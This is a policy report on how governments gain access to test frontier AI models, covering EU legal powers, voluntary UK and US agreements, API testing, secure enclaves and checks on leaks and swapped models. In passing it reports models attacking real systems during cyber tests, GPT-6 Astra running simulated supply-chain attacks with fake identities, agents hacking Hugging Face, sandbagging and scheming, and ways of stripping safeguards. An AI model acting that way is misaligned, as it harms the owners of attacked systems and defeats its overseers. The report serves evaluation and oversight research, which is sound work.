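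Congress has concentrated on making CAISI permanent. The bill that a House committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's current funding. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said this was not enough and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, Roll Call reported. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts. A legal basis would make CAISI harder to abolish, but a developer could still refuse to show it a model.

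A Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner goes further on penalties. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives a public body the right to test a model. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It also covers models that only the company uses, since developers must send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also relies on disclosure and incident reports.

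### Where legal power runs out

Unreleased models are the hardest case for the EU because the Act exempts research, development and testing before a model reaches the market. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Commission officials argue the exemption stops protecting a company once an escaped agent causes harm outside the lab. The Commission told Soares that the duties on developers of advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her that experts had not reached a consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market.

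The Commission has a better argument for models that a company already uses internally, for example to write its code. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and sells that system or puts it into service. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A frontier model that staff use every day could therefore fall under the Act even if no customer ever sees it. However, the Act counts a system that a company builds for itself as put into service only if it is used in the Union, so a model used only in California might still fall outside the Act.

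A developer can also avoid these laws by staying out of the market. The EU's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company that offers nothing in the EU has no sales there to lose, but its agents can still attack European computers over the internet. Smaller markets have less leverage. A British copy of the EU's law would be weaker because leaving the UK would cost a large developer much less than leaving the EU.

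The developer's home government may also block access. The United States has shown that it will apply export controls to models, and it could forbid an American company from giving its weights to a foreign regulator, which would force the company to break one country's law if it were legally required to provide them.

Delay may be the most practical problem. Fifteen weeks after its first requests, the AI Office was still reading answers. Before it can test a model against the developer's wishes, it has to consult the Board, write a decision and set a deadline, which the developer can ask to extend. A court challenge doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, but the court can order a suspension. Meanwhile, the developer may have replaced the model. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can say it has shut one model down and now uses another.

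The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, gives some idea of the pace of enforcement. Christoph says the Commission opened several cases within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of the early ones led to a fine in the first year. He argues that the cases still changed how platforms behaved. That may work for content moderation, where the same service continues from year to year, but it helps less if the evaluator needs to examine a particular model before release.

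A regulator also needs staff who can use its legal powers. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office already has the necessary powers but needs more resources, expertise and political backing.

### Developers' secrets and proportionality

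Developers have good reasons to resist handing over weights. The weights are among a company's most valuable assets, and the company can't recover a stolen copy. Employee-level access could also expose unreleased products and training methods. American companies may distrust the AI Office because it also has the task of promoting European AI.

The EU rules answer some of these concerns. The Commission must give reasons for a request and match the access to the request's purpose, and everyone who applies the Act has a general duty of confidentiality. Outside experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols. In proceedings over a fine, developers can mark their business secrets. If the Commission disagrees with a marking and wants to disclose the information, it must give the developer at least a week to object.

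The European Commission's implementing regulation sets no technical standard for storing a model's weights. A developer could reasonably refuse to send a copy until the Commission shows that it has a suitable facility for storing them. An evaluator will be in a stronger position, both in negotiations and in court, if it asks for weights only when it needs them for fine-tuning or studying the model's internal states.

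Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer facing a fine is entitled to see the documents on which the preliminary findings rely, with confidential passages removed. A few named lawyers and technical experts who are not its employees can see much more of the file. The Commission's internal documents are exempt from disclosure, but this exemption may not cover every test question used as evidence. Evaluators should therefore keep a reserve set of questions that they never cite in a case.

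### Clauses an effective access law needs

1. The law applies to every model above a set level of capability or training compute, from the start of the main training run, including models that only the company uses.
2. It covers any developer that offers a model in the country, and requires foreign developers to appoint a local representative who can receive orders.
3. The evaluator can demand a test because of a suspected risk, without first showing that the developer's documents are inadequate.
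4. The evaluator chooses the version. The developer must keep that version available for a fixed period so that others can repeat the work, a duty missing from the EU's implementing regulation.
5. The law itself names weights, internal states, fine-tuning, helpful-only models and the access that employees have. It also says when the state may hold its own copy of the weights.
6. Access comes with minimum speeds and usage limits, so that a developer can't comply in form only.
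7. The developer may not watch the tests or train on them, and the evaluator may inspect the systems to make sure.
8. Deadlines run in days or weeks, with one extension at most, and an appeal doesn't suspend access unless a court orders it.
9. Fines grow with each day of refusal, and the authority can keep a model off the market until the developer allows the test.
10. The state must meet a stated security standard before it receives weights, use what it learns only for the purposes in the law, and compensate the developer if it causes a leak.
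11. The evaluator can publish its findings without the developer's consent, after removing trade secrets and dangerous details.
12. The law provides a multi-year budget for the staff and computers that the tests require.

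## Testing under voluntary pre-release agreements

UK AISI and CAISI get access to unreleased models because developers agree to provide it. They usually do so under a memorandum of understanding, which is a signed statement of intent rather than a contract.

### How an agreement works

After the two sides sign, little happens until a new model is nearly ready. The developer then gives the evaluator access to a version of it, typically through an account on the developer's servers. The evaluator runs its tests and tells the developer privately what it found. The developer can fix the problems, add safeguards or do nothing, and it alone decides whether and when to release the model.

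Developers often keep adjusting a model until launch, so the public may get a different version from the one the evaluator tested. Evaluators should record the exact version they were given and rerun a small, fixed set of tests on the public version. If the scores differ by more than they do between repeated runs of a single version, the earlier findings may not apply to the public version.

Governments announced pre-release testing before they had worked out how to do it. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that governments and AI companies had agreed to test new models before release, but the details never became public. The following spring, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to launch models without letting the British institute test them first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was "a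 nice idea but very difficult to implement". That June, Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. MeriTalk reported that the British testers shared their results with the new US institute under an agreement between the two governments.

The US institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release, and planned to work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

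NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that point, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. It adds that developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Classified testing could keep secret test questions from the developer, provided the model itself runs inside the classified environment.

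The total shows that CAISI tests models regularly. But NIST doesn't break the total down by company or separate tests before release from those after it, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI sees every important model or only those that developers are willing to show.

### Published and secret terms

The British government has published its memoranda with three developers, while CAISI's terms are known mainly from press releases.

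| Agreement | Published terms on testing | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Access to major new models before and after release, joint research, feedback on safety | Renegotiated by May 2026 |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Evaluation before release, assessment afterwards, research, option of classified testing | Any product improvements are voluntary |
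| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks | Voluntary, not legally binding |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible expansion of work with UK AISI, including a programme for sharing technical information | Voluntary, not legally binding |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models, joint research | Voluntary, not legally binding, lasts 36 months |

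None of the British memoranda sets a testing period, specifies which version the developer must supply, or mentions publication. Nor do they state whether the developer may read a report before it is published or ask for changes. Only DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) promises any access to models. DSIT is the science department that then housed UK AISI. The memorandum describes this access as "priority" but doesn't define the term, which could mean access before the public or only before other researchers.

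DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) leaves any binding agreements unaffected, as do the other two memoranda, so more precise terms, such as rules on confidentiality and prior review, could be in separate contracts that the public can't see. NIST's two announcements don't mention prior review or a right to publish either.

The British government also keeps quiet about which models it has tested. In January 2026 an MP asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, and said the institute aimed to publish results where possible (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). So if UK AISI publishes nothing about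 a model, outsiders can't tell whether the institute never had access, found nothing of interest, or kept its findings private.

The White House has been even more secretive about the voluntary framework that followed the June 2026 executive order. After the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents, the government identified 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The withheld records include the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The group had also asked which "trusted partners" the framework covers and what legal authority it rests on.

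### UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's Astra models

UK AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, shows what an agreement can produce. That summer, several models had attacked real computer systems when told only to complete a cybersecurity test. UK AISI wanted to know before the release whether Astra would do the same.

Its testers used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole scenario. Even the computer systems that the tested model tries to reach are simulated, so nothing Astra did could affect a real system. The testers also turned off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

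GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). It created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra did such things more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

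The 29.2% depends on which scenarios the testers chose, so it does not estimate how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use, where the classifiers would also stop some attempts. Astra may also have detected that the systems were simulated, which could have made it more or less likely to attack. The comparison with the older models is more informative, because a jump between generations is harder to explain by the choice of scenarios alone.

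*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by UK AISI's cyber team, describes a later test that measured capability on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The designers planted no way in, and the network went through a security review, so a model had to find its own route. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

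The model's success in all 12 attempts is fairly strong evidence that its true success rate is above 78%. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time. But this result applies only to Zero Energy with the model's safeguards off, no security team watching the network, and a set-up error that gave the model a head start. Testers who find such an error after their access has ended can't repeat the test without going back to the developer.

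### Five days or twenty

Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in September 2025. Less information is available for the 2026 models. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) places UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra in the same week as the release, which suggests a window of days, though the work may have started earlier. In the United States, the June executive order mentions access up to 30 days before release. That is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's code gives as an example, but it is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within it.

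A team of five has 25 person-days in one working week and 100 in four. The difference in testing time is larger, because some tasks take equally long in either case. Suppose the team spends 15 person-days connecting the model to its test software, fixing what breaks and writing up the results. That leaves 10 person-days for testing in one week and 85 in four, more than eight times as many.

The table below is a rough guide to what such a team could do.

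| Type of test | 25 person-days | 100 person-days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing question sets | Full run with standard prompts | Also better prompts and tools where scores look too low |
| Existing cyber ranges and simulations | One round | Several rounds, with time to correct errors |
| Safeguards | Known attacks | New attacks by specialists, and a retest of the developer's fixes |
| Fine-tuning | One short run, if the software is ready | Several runs, to help separate hidden abilities from new learning |
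| Search for sandbagging | Too little time | A first investigation |
| Human uplift study | Too little time | Possible if the participants are ready and the group without the model has already finished |

That search needs more than a week. In the sandbagging game described earlier, the blue team's work came to 30 eight-hour days, which is more than the short window allows.

Extra staff can only partly make up for a short testing window. Twenty people can do 100 person-days of work in a week and read far more transcripts than a smaller team. But each round of elicitation depends on the results of the last one, and more staff don't make the model complete tasks any faster.

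Short windows also favour tests that already exist. Twelve runs of Zero Energy can run in parallel and finish within a few days, but UK AISI had to design, build and review the network beforehand. If a model has an unexpected dangerous ability, a team with five days will probably have no test for it. An evaluator that relies on pre-release access therefore needs to do most of its work between access windows.

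### The dispute over British access in autumn 2026

By June 2026, the US government had shown that it could cut off foreign users. Its export-control order against Anthropic covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, which by its wording included British government testers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, written that month, warned that the government could also compel companies to provide what they had been offering voluntarily.

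Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved users, on 1 September. American bodies received it for testing, but UK AISI didn't. Kelly (2026) noted in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time UK AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that it raised fears of protectionism among US developers. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners. The Cabinet Office said only that UK AISI continued to work closely with the industry, including Anthropic. In the same week, UK AISI was testing OpenAI's Astra.

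On 22 September Anthropic launched another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched two more, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

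A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the US went first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the US either had already reviewed Astra when UK AISI tested it or hadn't applied the policy consistently.

Anthropic appeared to have complied, at least with Mythos 5.1, and declined to comment. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute didn't have access to that model. It is less clear what OpenAI did, and it also declined to comment. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that UK AISI would not get either company's new models.

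The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the change followed private lobbying by Narayan, and lists Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models the institute could see again.

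The dispute is often said to have lasted 17 days, which is the time between the first report of the request and the report of its reversal. But the reversal came 40 days after Mythos 5.1 launched, too late for pre-release testing of that model.

All three British memoranda remained in place throughout. Google DeepMind's promise of priority access was less than a year old and had more than two years left. Companies could withhold a model without breaking a contract, so the British government had nothing to enforce and lobbied instead. A memorandum with a developer also can't bind the developer's home government, which mattered more in this case.

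The White House had asked to go first, not to exclude the British permanently. But if a US review takes the full 30 days and the developer releases the model the next day, UK AISI gets no time with the model before release, just as it would under a ban.

Evaluators can still negotiate better terms. They could ask for at least 20 working days, a named version that stays available after release, the right to publish without the developer's consent, and immediate notice if a third party asks the developer to withhold a model. These terms would not have stopped the White House, but with notice, UK AISI would have known early that it needed another way to study the models. If the terms had been public, a company's departure from them would also have been obvious.

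### Whether dependence softens criticism

The best argument for these agreements is that no other route currently gives UK AISI or CAISI the same combination of early access and reduced safeguards. Customers and people who download open weights have to wait for the release, and the EU's legal procedure is slow. Developers can also act on private feedback immediately. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes work in 2025 in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes deep access, including to helpful-only versions. The testers found several flaws, and one set was fixed within one business day, which is fast enough for even a short pre-release window.

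Developers may also be more open with bodies that can't punish them. RUSI observes that they are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. This supports keeping some testing voluntary, but it also leads to the main objection, which is that an evaluator that wants to see the next model has a reason to avoid hurting the developer.

Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found a similar problem with outside research in general, where developers decide who gets access and can favour work that matches their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. Government institutes have more bargaining power than academics, but their governments also want other things from the same companies. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers the use of AI in public services and investment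 in infrastructure as well as security research. A harsh report could therefore be awkward for a minister even if the testers felt free to write it.

UK AISI's public record doesn't suggest that it simply protects developers. It published the supply-chain findings, which were unflattering to OpenAI, on 28 September, in the middle of the dispute and 25 days after Astra's release. But OpenAI had itself rated Astra's cyber capability as "critical", so a finding that the model was dangerous in this area didn't contradict the company. It would be stronger evidence if UK AISI publicly disputed a developer's claim that a model was safe.

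Any softening is more likely to affect what stays unpublished. An evaluator might drop a line of questioning that annoys the developer, or settle for a private warning when the public should know. Outsiders can't measure this without a list of every test an institute has begun. UK AISI could publish such a list after a delay, giving the model, the dates and whether a report followed for each test, while keeping sensitive results secret.

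### How independent the findings are

1. *Who chose the model and version?* The developer. An evaluator can ask for a particular model, but it can't insist, and it may not know which unreleased models exist.
2. *Who set the questions and methods?* Mostly the evaluator, and this is where the route does best. UK AISI designed its own simulations and its own network, though a short window and missing tools can rule out some methods.
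3. *Who could watch, limit or stop the tests?* The developer, if the model runs on its servers. Its home government can also stop them, as Britain found. Testing in a classified environment could prevent the developer from watching, but not from refusing the next model.
4. *Who could change or block publication?* The public can't tell, because any terms on prior review are secret. UK AISI has published unwelcome results, so developers don't block everything. In CAISI's case, the evaluator's own government may be the greater obstacle.
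5. *Can someone else repeat the work?* Only with the developer's help. A second institute with its own agreement could run the same tests while the version remains available. Once the model is on sale, anyone can test the public version, but usually not with its safeguards off.

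## Testing through an API that the developer runs

A state evaluator without an agreement can still test most closed models once they are on sale, by opening an ordinary account and paying to send questions to the developer's API. Two other forms of access run through the developer's interface. With a *research account*, the developer lifts some customer restrictions, such as by turning off filters or raising usage limits. In *remote inspection*, the evaluator's code runs beside the model on a protected machine, and only the results that both sides have agreed on leave the machine.

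| Form | Who can get it today | Developer's consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary account | Any customer who accepts the terms, including a government | No special consent |
| Research account | Researchers the developer selects, and institutes with an agreement | Needed for each evaluator |
| Remote inspection | Partners in a few pilots, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Needed for each test, unless a law compels it |

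Some models aren't available to every paying customer. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to users it had approved, so after missing the pre-release test, UK AISI would have needed Anthropic's approval to buy access.

### Obstacles for ordinary customers

Tests for dangerous capabilities consist largely of requests that customers aren't allowed to make. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models. A tester who asks for help with a cyber-attack breaks the same rule as a criminal who does, and the company can close the account or sue. Terms change, so the evaluator's lawyers should read the current version before each test.

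A company is unlikely to sue a government, but it may well suspend the evaluator's account. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Suspension can also bias the results, because it is most likely to follow the most dangerous requests. If the evaluator saves those for last, it may never get to send them. Sending the requests in random order reduces this problem. In a test of safeguards, the suspension is a finding, and the report should state how many harmful answers the evaluator received before the suspension.

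Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given period, may leave the evaluator with too few answers for a statistically significant result. Safeguards also leave gaps in the results, and when an answer is missing, outsiders often can't tell whether a filter caught the request, the model refused or the user interface cut the response short.

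Suppose an evaluator sets 200 tasks. The model completes 40 and fails 60, and safeguards block the other 100. A score of 20% counts every blocked task as a failure. Without the safeguards, the model might have completed none of the blocked tasks or all of them, so its true score lies between 20% and 70%. The evaluator can't assume the 40% success rate on the unblocked tasks applies to the rest, because safeguards don't block tasks at random. The evaluator should publish the range and count blocked tasks separately from failures.

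Developers can update or retire a model during a study. The evaluator should request a dated version where the API offers one, save every answer with its time and settings, and repeat a small set of control questions each day.

Despite these obstacles, outside researchers have found serious flaws in released models. Longpre and colleagues list attacks in languages with few speakers, automatically generated prompts that defeat safeguards, and ways to remove safeguards through the companies' fine-tuning services. The fine-tuning attacks show that customers sometimes get more than black-box access.

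### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise two kinds of protection to researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would not take legal action against these researchers. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would also not suspend their accounts for this testing. Because companies can't easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker, they suggested that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits approve researchers' accounts, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

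In 2022 the US Justice Department advised prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But its definition of that research covers security flaws, and a model that explains how to make a weapon may not have a security flaw in the usual sense. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointed out that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

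The proposal has since led to a voluntary scheme. By January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, had introduced a safe harbour for AI research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). HackerOne says it covers attempts to bypass safeguards and to provoke unintended outputs. Each organisation with a programme decides whether to adopt it. CyberScoop reported that those that do promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if a third party makes a claim against them.

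These promises mainly address the legal half of the proposal. The technical half matters more to a state evaluator, because a closed account ends the test immediately. The evaluator should check whether the developer has adopted the scheme and ask for written protection against suspension. But asking reveals who the tester is, which may defeat the purpose of using an ordinary account. The EU code's ban on retaliation offers broader protection, but only from companies that have signed the code.

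### From research accounts to structured access

A research account removes some of these obstacles, but the developer decides who gets one. Longpre and colleagues considered the 2024 programmes a poor substitute for independent access. The programmes had little funding, and applicants without contacts at the company sometimes received no reply. There was a strong impression that knowing employees at OpenAI helped people get into its programme.

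Research accounts are a simple kind of structured access, which lets people use a model through a controlled interface for agreed kinds of study without receiving its weights. Toby Shevlane set out the idea in 2022 as an alternative to publishing a model's weights. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager applied it to outside research and asked what kinds of access researchers needed. Charnock and colleagues explain that such an interface can offer some grey-box and white-box tools. For instance, an evaluator could submit a list of prompts and receive the model's internal states for each one.

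MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal by Apollo Research to let outsiders test versions of a model from partway through training, because signs of scheming may appear in them and vanish before the final version. The developer could run a fixed set of tests for the evaluator or provide an API to the intermediate versions. To protect its secrets, it could keep the testing on its own machines and limit how much data leaves them.

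When evaluators depend on the developer for access, the developer can exclude the most important question. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, investigators from the evaluation group METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked through about 1,300 transcripts. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose during training.

### How a secure enclave works

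Remote inspection is meant to let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions, a problem that research accounts leave unsolved. The developer can send the weights, and the evaluator the questions, to a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign statements that outsiders can check. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the running software, a step called attestation. Each party sends its data only if this fingerprint matches that of the software it has approved.

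OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for secure computing, tried this in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a procedure that went roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic and UK AISI each set up a server with OpenMined's software, PySyft. Anthropic supplied the model and UK AISI the test data, each with a fake version that had the same format.
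2. They set up an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, using an Nvidia H100 chip.
3. A researcher wrote the test code using only the fake versions, and specified what could go in and come out.
4. Both organisations read and approved the code, and could check the enclave's fingerprint.
5. The model and test data travelled to the enclave over an encrypted channel.
6. The enclave ran the test and sent the results to the researcher alone.
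7. It then deleted what remained and shut down.

The pilot had no real secrets to protect. It used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. The researcher could also see the model's full design, which a developer would want to conceal for a frontier model.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google let outside evaluators test a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with secret prompts in 2026. The test ran in an enclave on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that audits AI companies, used questions on weapons, cyber-attacks and other hazards that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a state evaluator, used its own secret prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean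 context. Google saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

The developer and the evaluator may also want to hide parts of their code. In the 2024 pilot, both sides read all the code, so they knew it wouldn't send secrets elsewhere. The newer design lets them hide some of it, but the hidden code can call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. An evaluator can therefore approve code that it can't fully read.

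### Costs and failures of the pilots

Encryption adds little computing overhead on suitable chips. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, based on Nvidia's measurements, although *Attestable Audits* (2025) reports a 2.2-fold overhead for a prototype on Amazon's cloud. The human work takes longer than the computing. The 2024 pilot, which used five rows of public data, took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that (about 4%) went to transfer and computation. When the material is secret, legal agreements and code review take up most of the effort.

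The Google test fell short of its design in several ways. Rewriting the model's software to use only open-source components would have taken too long, so the parties couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave should let the evaluator rely on the chipmaker instead of the developer, but in this test the evaluator still had to rely partly on Google.

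A state evaluator could reduce this dependence by launching the enclave itself on another company's cloud. The party that launches the enclave pays for it, and its only special power is to switch the enclave off. The developer could then still refuse to approve a test, but it couldn't end one halfway through. The state should also insist on a verification service that the developer doesn't run.

Model size is another obstacle. Flash Lite ran on a single chip, but the largest models need many. The timing of messages between those chips could reveal how a model works, a risk already identified in OpenMined's first pilot. Enclaves are therefore not yet a proven way to test the largest frontier models.

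CAISI is also working on this method, under a research agreement with OpenMined announced in March 2026 (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). The work will use PySyft to test with confidential models, data or questions, and will feed into voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI, including its effects on productivity. The announcement names no developer that has agreed to provide a model, so CAISI still needs a developer's consent. Developers may soon have more reason to give it because, according to MINT Research, an Illinois law will require those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028.

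### Keeping the questions secret

Every question sent through an ordinary API reaches the developer as readable text and may end up in the next model's training data, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite earlier research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models.

Contracts and promises not to log the questions offer some protection. Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says such measures have "long kept external test prompts confidential". But an outsider can't easily confirm that the questions stayed confidential, and an ordinary customer can't order a developer to disable logging, as the EU can.

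The simplest remedy is to treat every question sent through an API as used and to keep writing new ones. An institute can also detect a leak by withholding some questions. Suppose it writes 800 questions and sends a random half through the API, and the developer's next model scores 80% on the exposed half and 70% on the withheld half. With 400 questions in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points, so this gap suggests a leak. With only 100 in each half, chance could explain a gap of up to about 12 points. The comparison exposes the withheld questions too, so the institute needs another reserve for the model after that.

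In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) to test models on sequestered data, which developers never receive. Data owners supply a dataset and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST publishes the scores by model name (NIST, 2026). Models must fit NIST's interface, and NIST protects both models and data as controlled unclassified information (NIST, *FAQs*). The data stays sequestered only if NIST runs the models itself, since sending the data to a developer's server would expose it.

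So far, AITE is of little use for studying dangerous frontier models. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, with 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), 10,000 on human genetic variants, and 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. AITE launched with results from one open-source example model. A state evaluator could borrow the design for security tests, but developers would still need to submit their closed models.

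### Hiding who is asking

A developer that recognises a government account could tighten the filters on it or serve it a different model. There is no published evidence that any developer has done this to a state evaluator, but an independent finding shouldn't depend on the developer choosing not to.

Buying access through a cloud company that hosts the model can make it harder for the developer to recognise the evaluator. Before relying on this, the evaluator should get the host to confirm in writing what it passes on to the developer, including any account names, prompts and reports of misuse. The developer may also recognise the evaluator from its questions, particularly if they resemble tests the evaluator has published.

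A cloud host is another company that could alter the model. Hosts sometimes compress a model to save money (quantization), fine-tune it, or add a hidden watermark to its answers. The evaluator therefore needs a way to check whether the host has changed the model.

### Checking which model answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a statistical test for whether two endpoints, the addresses where software sends requests, produce answers from the same distribution. The evaluator sends the same prompts to both endpoints, with the same settings, and collects several answers to each prompt.

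It then scores how similar pairs of answers are, for example by the share of positions at which they have the same character. Let S_AA be the average similarity between two answers from endpoint A, S_BB the same for endpoint B, and S_AB the average between an answer from A and one from B. The difference between the endpoints is:

D = S_AA + S_BB − 2 × S_AB

If endpoints A and B serve the same model, answers from different endpoints should be about as similar as answers from the same endpoint, so D should be close to zero. With similarities of 0.60 within A, 0.58 within B and 0.54 between them, D is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.10. To test whether chance could explain this, the evaluator pools the answers to each prompt, randomly splits them into two groups and recalculates D, repeating this many times. If the original D is higher than 95% of the recalculated values, the endpoints probably differ.

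Gao and colleagues' test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%) when it used an average of ten answers per prompt. In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag only one or two of the 31 by chance.

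Later work found weaknesses in this test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), it usually detected quantized versions of smaller models at little more than its false-alarm rate. It also failed when an endpoint used a different model for only a fifth of its answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced an alternative that, on mathematics questions, was better at detecting models compressed to 4 bits per weight. With milder compression to 8 bits, both methods were close to useless for two of the three models. One provider's results were anomalous only because its API left out the space at the start of each answer. A difference between endpoints therefore justifies investigation but doesn't prove that anyone has swapped the model.

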